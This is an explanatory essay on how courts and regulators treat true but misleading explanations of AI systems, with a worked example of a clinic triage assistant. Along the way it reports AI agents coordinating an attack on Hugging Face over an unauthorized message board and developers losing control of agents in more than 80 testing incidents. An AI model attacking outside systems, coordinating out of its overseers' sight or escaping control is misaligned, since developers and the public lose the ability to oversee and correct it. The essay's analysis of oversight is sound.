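The investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face shows what outsiders can add even with limited access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents coordinating the attack over several days on an unauthorized shared message board, whereas the members of Congress had pictured a single agent. The report also states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, an assurance that readers of a company's own summary seldom get.

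Specialists can be surprised too. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident "absolutely wild". So a specialist's expectations also need testing against what a system does, including when she is advising the committee.

The investigators had only six days at OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. It would establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive people, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR also suggests starting with narrower investigations, which could establish basic facts sooner. These may be more useful to a committee that has to vote next month.

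The terms of access matter as much as the time. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, METR's report as posted on the online forum LessWrong, criticized OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have full editorial independence and the kind of access the NTSB has after a transport accident. An overseer who receives an outside report should ask who chose the investigators, what they could not see, and whether the company could change the text.

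### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a company wants a state health department to let clinics use its AI assistant without a nurse reading every patient's message. The company's witness says, "It works like a careful nurse, and in testing it sent 99% of emergencies to a doctor."

The official who has to decide is not an engineer. She starts by listing what she would expect of a careful nurse, including recognizing an emergency described in ordinary words and connecting today's message with yesterday's. The company says the assistant can recognize such an emergency but reads each message separately, so she can't expect it to connect messages from different days.

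She then asks what the 99% is a percentage of. The company's own doctors wrote 200 emergency messages, and the assistant passed on 198. When she asks which group had the worst results, she learns that both misses were among the 20 messages in Spanish. Two misses in 20 messages are too few to establish a miss rate, but they are a good reason to test more.

A patients' group instead compares the assistant to a smoke alarm, saying that it reacts to words such as "chest pain" without understanding anything. The two comparisons imply different responses to "Dad's mouth is drooping and he keeps dropping his cup", which describes a possible stroke without using any alarming words, and to "The chest pain I had last year turned out to be heartburn."

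Next, her staff read the company's contract with clinics and find that it requires a staff member to review every message. The official asks whether the company will remove that requirement, and it refuses. The refusal is weak evidence, because a cautious lawyer might insist on the requirement even for an excellent product.

Finally, she arranges a prediction test. Doctors with no connection to the company write 150 new messages in English, which the company doesn't see before the test. A university laboratory runs the messages on the version of the assistant that clinics would use. The official writes down how many messages of each kind the assistant should pass to a doctor under each comparison.

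| Messages (50 of each kind) | Expected from a careful nurse | Expected from a smoke alarm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies in alarming words | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| Emergencies in ordinary words | 48 | 5 | 31 |
| Harmless messages with alarming words | 5 | 45 | 22 |

The company's comparison made the assistant sound much safer than it is, and the patients' group's comparison to a smoke alarm made it sound much less safe. If people describe 30% of real emergencies in ordinary words, the assistant will miss about 13% of all emergencies. The company's figure implied 1%, and the smoke alarm comparison implied 28%.

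The official refuses permission for now. She tells the company which kind of message caused the trouble, but withholds the messages so that it can't train the assistant on them. Three months later, the company returns with a new version and says it has fixed the problem.

The doctors write ten more messages describing emergencies in ordinary words, and the assistant passes on all ten. If it still missed 38% of such messages, it would have less than a 1% chance of doing this, so the company has almost certainly improved it. But an assistant that missed 5% would still pass on all ten 60% of the time. To be reasonably confident that it misses no more than 2%, the official would need about 150 such messages with no misses, and another 150 in Spanish.

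## What does the law do about explanations that are true but misleading?

The film producer Samuel Bronston had to answer questions under oath in the 1960s after his company went bankrupt. A creditor's lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had any. Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." That was also true, but he had kept a large personal account in Switzerland for about five years. The lawyer didn't follow up, and a jury later convicted Bronston of perjury.

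The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in 1973. It held that a literally true but unresponsive answer is not perjury, even if the witness means to mislead. It also held that questioners must ask precisely enough to get the information they want. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases*, a page of guidance for prosecutors, quotes the Court's view that recognizing an evasion is the lawyer's responsibility.

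The Court distinguished Bronston's answer from that of a witness who has entered a shop 50 times and, when asked how often, says "five". The questioner can't tell from "five" that something is missing, whereas Bronston had visibly switched from talking about himself to talking about his company. This distinction assumes that the questioner can see the switch. Suppose a senator asks whether a model has ever got round its restrictions, and the developer answers that it passed every test in the company's safety framework. An engineer would notice that this answers a different question, but a senator short of time might well take it to mean "no".

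In 2025 the Court similarly ruled that another criminal law does not cover statements that are misleading but not false. Patrick Thompson, a Chicago politician, had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans. The Federal Docket's *Thompson v. United States (U.S. Supreme Court, March 2025)* (2025) reports that he told a federal agency collecting the failed bank's debts that he had borrowed $110,000, the amount of one loan. The law forbids "any false statement" made to influence the agency. The ABA Journal's *Merely misleading statements aren’t illegal under false statements law, Supreme Court says* reports that Chief Justice John Roberts listed words people use for shady statements, including "false" and "misleading", and observed that "only one of those words appears in the statute". The Court left open whether Thompson's statement was false. So whether a half-truth is illegal can depend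 on whether the legislature wrote "false" or "false or misleading".

### Concealing a fact from the government

Perjury requires an oath, but section 1001 of the federal criminal code also covers unsworn statements. It makes it a crime to conceal a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". This might cover answers like Bronston's, but the law has two important limits.

The *False Statements Accountability Act of 1996* limits how section 1001 applies to the legislative branch. It covers only administrative matters, such as procurement and legally required filings, and investigations or reviews under the authority of a committee or other congressional body. The House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 were not acting under a committee's authority, so section 1001 probably didn't cover the companies' replies. It would have covered replies to a committee investigation.

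The other limit is that concealment is generally a crime only when there is a duty to disclose. In 2008 a federal appeals court overturned the concealment convictions of David Safavian, an official who had asked for ethics advice about a golf trip with a lobbyist without describing all their dealings. The court rejected the argument that anyone who starts talking to the government must tell it everything relevant. Prosecutors have a stronger case when a rule requires a specific report, as one did when Cruise left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

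### Rules written for AI

Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) describes two bans in California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models may not make materially "false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risks from those models or about how they manage the risks. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own published safety framework.

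These bans cover few of the explanations that lay overseers hear. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of event, such as the model giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A misleading figure about a benefits screener, a robotaxi or a memorized novel would not be covered. A claim that a company tests its hacking agents in a secure environment might be, because it describes how the company manages such a risk.

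SB 53 exempts a developer's statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators added this exemption during drafting and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An engineer who honestly quotes a flattering figure has acted in good faith, but a court could still find the statement unreasonable if an unflattering figure was in the same table. A manager who deliberately leaves out the unflattering figure meets neither condition.

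Reasonableness can be hard to assess. Suppose SB 53 covered Anthropic's statement that its models had believed the internet connection was simulated, and the statement turned out to be wrong. A judge, who would also be a non-expert overseer, would have to decide whether the company could reasonably rely on the models' written reasoning despite its own researchers' doubts about such evidence.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the National Law Review, its original version banned knowingly false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents produced under the Act. In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that brought the Act closer to California's law. The law firm Davis Polk says the amended ban covers large developers' materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their own frameworks, with the same good-faith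 exemption. A regulator would no longer have to prove that the company knew its statement was misleading, but a company that had reasonable grounds for its mistake would be exempt.

The European Union's AI Act instead penalizes bad answers to an authority's questions. National authorities can fine a company up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information in reply to a request. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for doing the same, if they acted intentionally or negligently. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the 3% limit is €600 million, far more than California's $1 million.

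The Commission has used a similar power under its merger rules to fine a company over a technical explanation. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it could not reliably match people's accounts on the two services automatically. In 2016, WhatsApp announced changes that allowed such matching. The Commission concluded that the matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this, and in 2017 it fined the company €110 million. Facebook said the errors were unintentional. The merger stood because the Commission had not based its approval on that answer alone. An authority can therefore sometimes prove that a technical explanation was misleading, but in this case it took three years, and the problem came to light only because the company later moved to match accounts across the two services.

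### What courts require of experts

Criminal law punishes people after they make a misleading statement, if a prosecutor can prove the case, while rules on expert evidence set conditions that an expert or the party calling the expert must meet before the court relies on the expert's evidence.

In England, an expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to whoever instructed or paid him. Under the civil rules, experts must consider all material facts, including those that might detract from their opinion, and summarize the range of opinion where specialists disagree. An expert who gave a true but one-sided account would therefore breach his duty, even though Bronston, as an ordinary witness, could do much the same without committing perjury. But the rule works only if the expert knows about it and somebody notices a breach. English courts had long recognized this duty when Gareth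 Jenkins gave evidence for the Post Office about Horizon, and it did not protect the sub-postmasters.

American federal courts rely more on the judge. Rule 702 lets an expert testify only if the testimony would help the jury, is based on sufficient facts, and reliably applies reliable methods to the case. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to these rules, explains that many courts had been treating these requirements as questions for the jury. Since December 2023, the rule has expressly required the party offering the expert to show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets the requirements. The other side therefore doesn't have to prove the testimony wrong. The rule's value still depends on judges' ability to recognize weak science, and the judges in Kovera's experiments were as willing to admit a flawed study as a sound one.

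A party might try to avoid Rule 702 by showing the jury an AI system's output without calling an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's standards to that output. The committee published a draft in August 2025 and received mixed comments. In May 2026 it decided not to recommend the rule for now. Its revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and would allow other proof only in exceptional circumstances.

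Some commenters wanted courts to accept unbiased validation tests without an expert. They have a good argument, because nobody can fully explain how a language model produced a particular output, and an explanation can be convincing without predicting anything. An expert would still help by telling the judge what the tests covered. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* says the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The rule was still a proposal in December 2026.

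### Half-truths to investors and customers

American law protects investors from misleading statements better than it protects members of Congress. A company may not leave out a material fact if the omission makes what it has told investors misleading. The Supreme Court clarified in 2024 that this rule covers half-truths but not complete silence. In Justice Sonia Sotomayor's example, a child who ate a whole cake is silent if he doesn't tell his parents, but tells a half-truth if he says he had dessert.

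The Securities and Exchange Commission has brought several cases over "AI washing", or exaggerated claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000. Delphia had said that it used its clients' data in its machine learning. That was false, so the case shows little about how the agency would treat a true but misleading statement.

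The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, requires companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they advertise it. It also considers the overall impression an advertisement creates, including the effect of what it omits. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which advertised its software for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the agency, the software had been trained or fine-tuned mainly for academic writing and was only 53% accurate in independent testing on general text. Even if the 98% figure was true for academic writing, customers were using the product on other kinds of text.

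State attorneys general have similar powers. On 14 October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI in separate state courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and not adequately disclosing known risks. The states also argue that OpenAI made people think ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They want penalties, damages and changes to the product, and some want to restrict the development of self-improving models.

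OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Some of the allegations may concern an older product, since OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers in August. Fortune also reports that OpenAI said a review of "misaligned models" had found nothing close to the July attack on Hugging Face.

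A month later, California brought its own case. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its monitoring was robust and its test environments were secure, while failing to follow its own policies. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

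All of OpenAI's statements could be true. There could have been many smaller incidents even if there was "nothing close" to an attack by 700 agents, and describing 27 incidents does not rule out others. The gap may also have innocent explanations, such as different definitions of an incident or discoveries made after publication. But California's unfair competition law can apply to true statements that are likely to deceive the public, so the state would not have to prove that OpenAI lied.

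The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and the total depends heavily on what counts as a violation. If a court counted 53 undisclosed incidents against both defendants, the maximum would be $265,000. If it counted a million misled users against one defendant, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted individual communications as violations and set the penalty at $1,250 each.

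### Can an analogy be false?

The company that wanted clinics to use its AI assistant told a health official, "It works like a careful nurse, and in testing it sent 99% of emergencies to a doctor." The figure was accurate for messages the company's own doctors had written, but the assistant did much worse in the official's independent test. How the law would treat the nurse comparison and the 99% figure depends on where the company makes those claims.

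| Where the company says it | "Works like a careful nurse" | "99% of emergencies" |
|---|---|---|
| Sworn testimony to Congress | Probably too vague to be perjury | True, so not perjury |
| Public statement in California, under SB 53 | Not about catastrophic risk | Not about catastrophic risk |
| Reply to a request under the EU's AI Act | Could be misleading | Could be incomplete without the results for each group |
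| Expert evidence in an English court | The expert should mention facts that count against the comparison | The expert should mention who wrote the messages |
| Advertisement to American patients | The company would need evidence for what patients take it to mean | Misleading if patients think it covers messages like theirs |

The last row has a real precedent in DoNotPay, which advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. The agency thus treated an analogy as a factual claim about performance that the company should have been able to support.

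In a criminal case, a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company's witness knew his statement was false. The witness could say that by "careful nurse" he meant only that the assistant is patient and polite. American courts have a better method for judging misleading advertisements when one competitor sues another. The company that sues can survey people who have seen the advertisement and compare their answers with those of people who have seen a neutral version. Suppose 45% of people who read "careful nurse" expect the assistant to connect today's message with yesterday's, compared with 15% of people who read a plain description. The analogy would then account for the false belief in about 30% of readers, and courts have often accepted around 20% as enough to show that an advertisement is misleading.

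Such a survey measures what listeners expect, so it can identify a misleading explanation without evidence of the speaker's intent. It works less well for a hearing, where the audience may be a dozen legislators who are unlikely to answer one. Someone would also have to test the system to show that the listeners' expectations are wrong, and the company may control access to the system.

These rules restrict critics less than developers. The patients' group that compared the assistant to a smoke alarm sells no product and has no investors, so consumer and securities law will rarely cover it, and SB 53 binds only developers. There are good reasons for this, since campaigners usually lack the developer's records and need freedom to be wrong in public. Government lawyers also have wide protection for what they write in a complaint. Idaho's lawsuit, as quoted by Fortune, refers to "a plausible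 threat of civilizational collapse", and OpenAI can dispute this in court but could hardly sue over it. Legislators therefore can't assume that the threat of liability has kept an alarming description accurate.

### More accurate or just vaguer?

A developer who fears liability for a misleading statement can make it more accurate, make it vaguer, or say nothing. Vague praise such as "industry-leading" is safe because American courts usually treat it as puffery, a boast that no reasonable person relies on. OpenAI's mention of parental controls and break reminders is more useful to an overseer than such praise, because someone can check whether these features exist and work.

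Suppose an honest developer publishes a precise figure, and there is a 2% chance that a court will wrongly find it misleading and impose a $1 million penalty. The expected cost is $20,000 plus legal fees. The developer can avoid that cost by publishing a vague statement instead, such as "We take safety extremely seriously." A commenter on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* similarly objects that companies may find it safest to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The good-faith exemption reduces this problem by protecting honest mistakes, so it is more than a loophole. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, so they can't stay entirely silent.

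Research on company disclosures suggests that the risk of lawsuits can make companies say less. A 1995 federal law gave American companies more protection from lawsuits over forecasts that turned out wrong. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found in 2001 that technology companies published more forecasts after the law passed. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk found in 2009 that companies tended to provide less information after shareholders sued them over their disclosures. But earnings forecasts differ from explanations of how an AI system works, and less information isn't necessarily worse if the missing part was misleading.

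A developer gains little from vagueness when a rule requires it to answer a specific question and penalizes incomplete or misleading replies. "We monitor our agents closely" is acceptable in a speech, but it is an incomplete answer to "How many times in the past year did you lose control of an agent during testing?" Like Bronston's questioner, the regulator has to know what to ask, but she can spend months preparing the question, get help from specialists, and ask every company the same thing.

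Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amended RAISE Act gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules. If that power extends to standard questions about testing, the department could define "loss-of-control incident" and require every large developer to report its incidents. In California, the attorney general had to open an investigation to learn that OpenAI's count of such incidents was more than 80.
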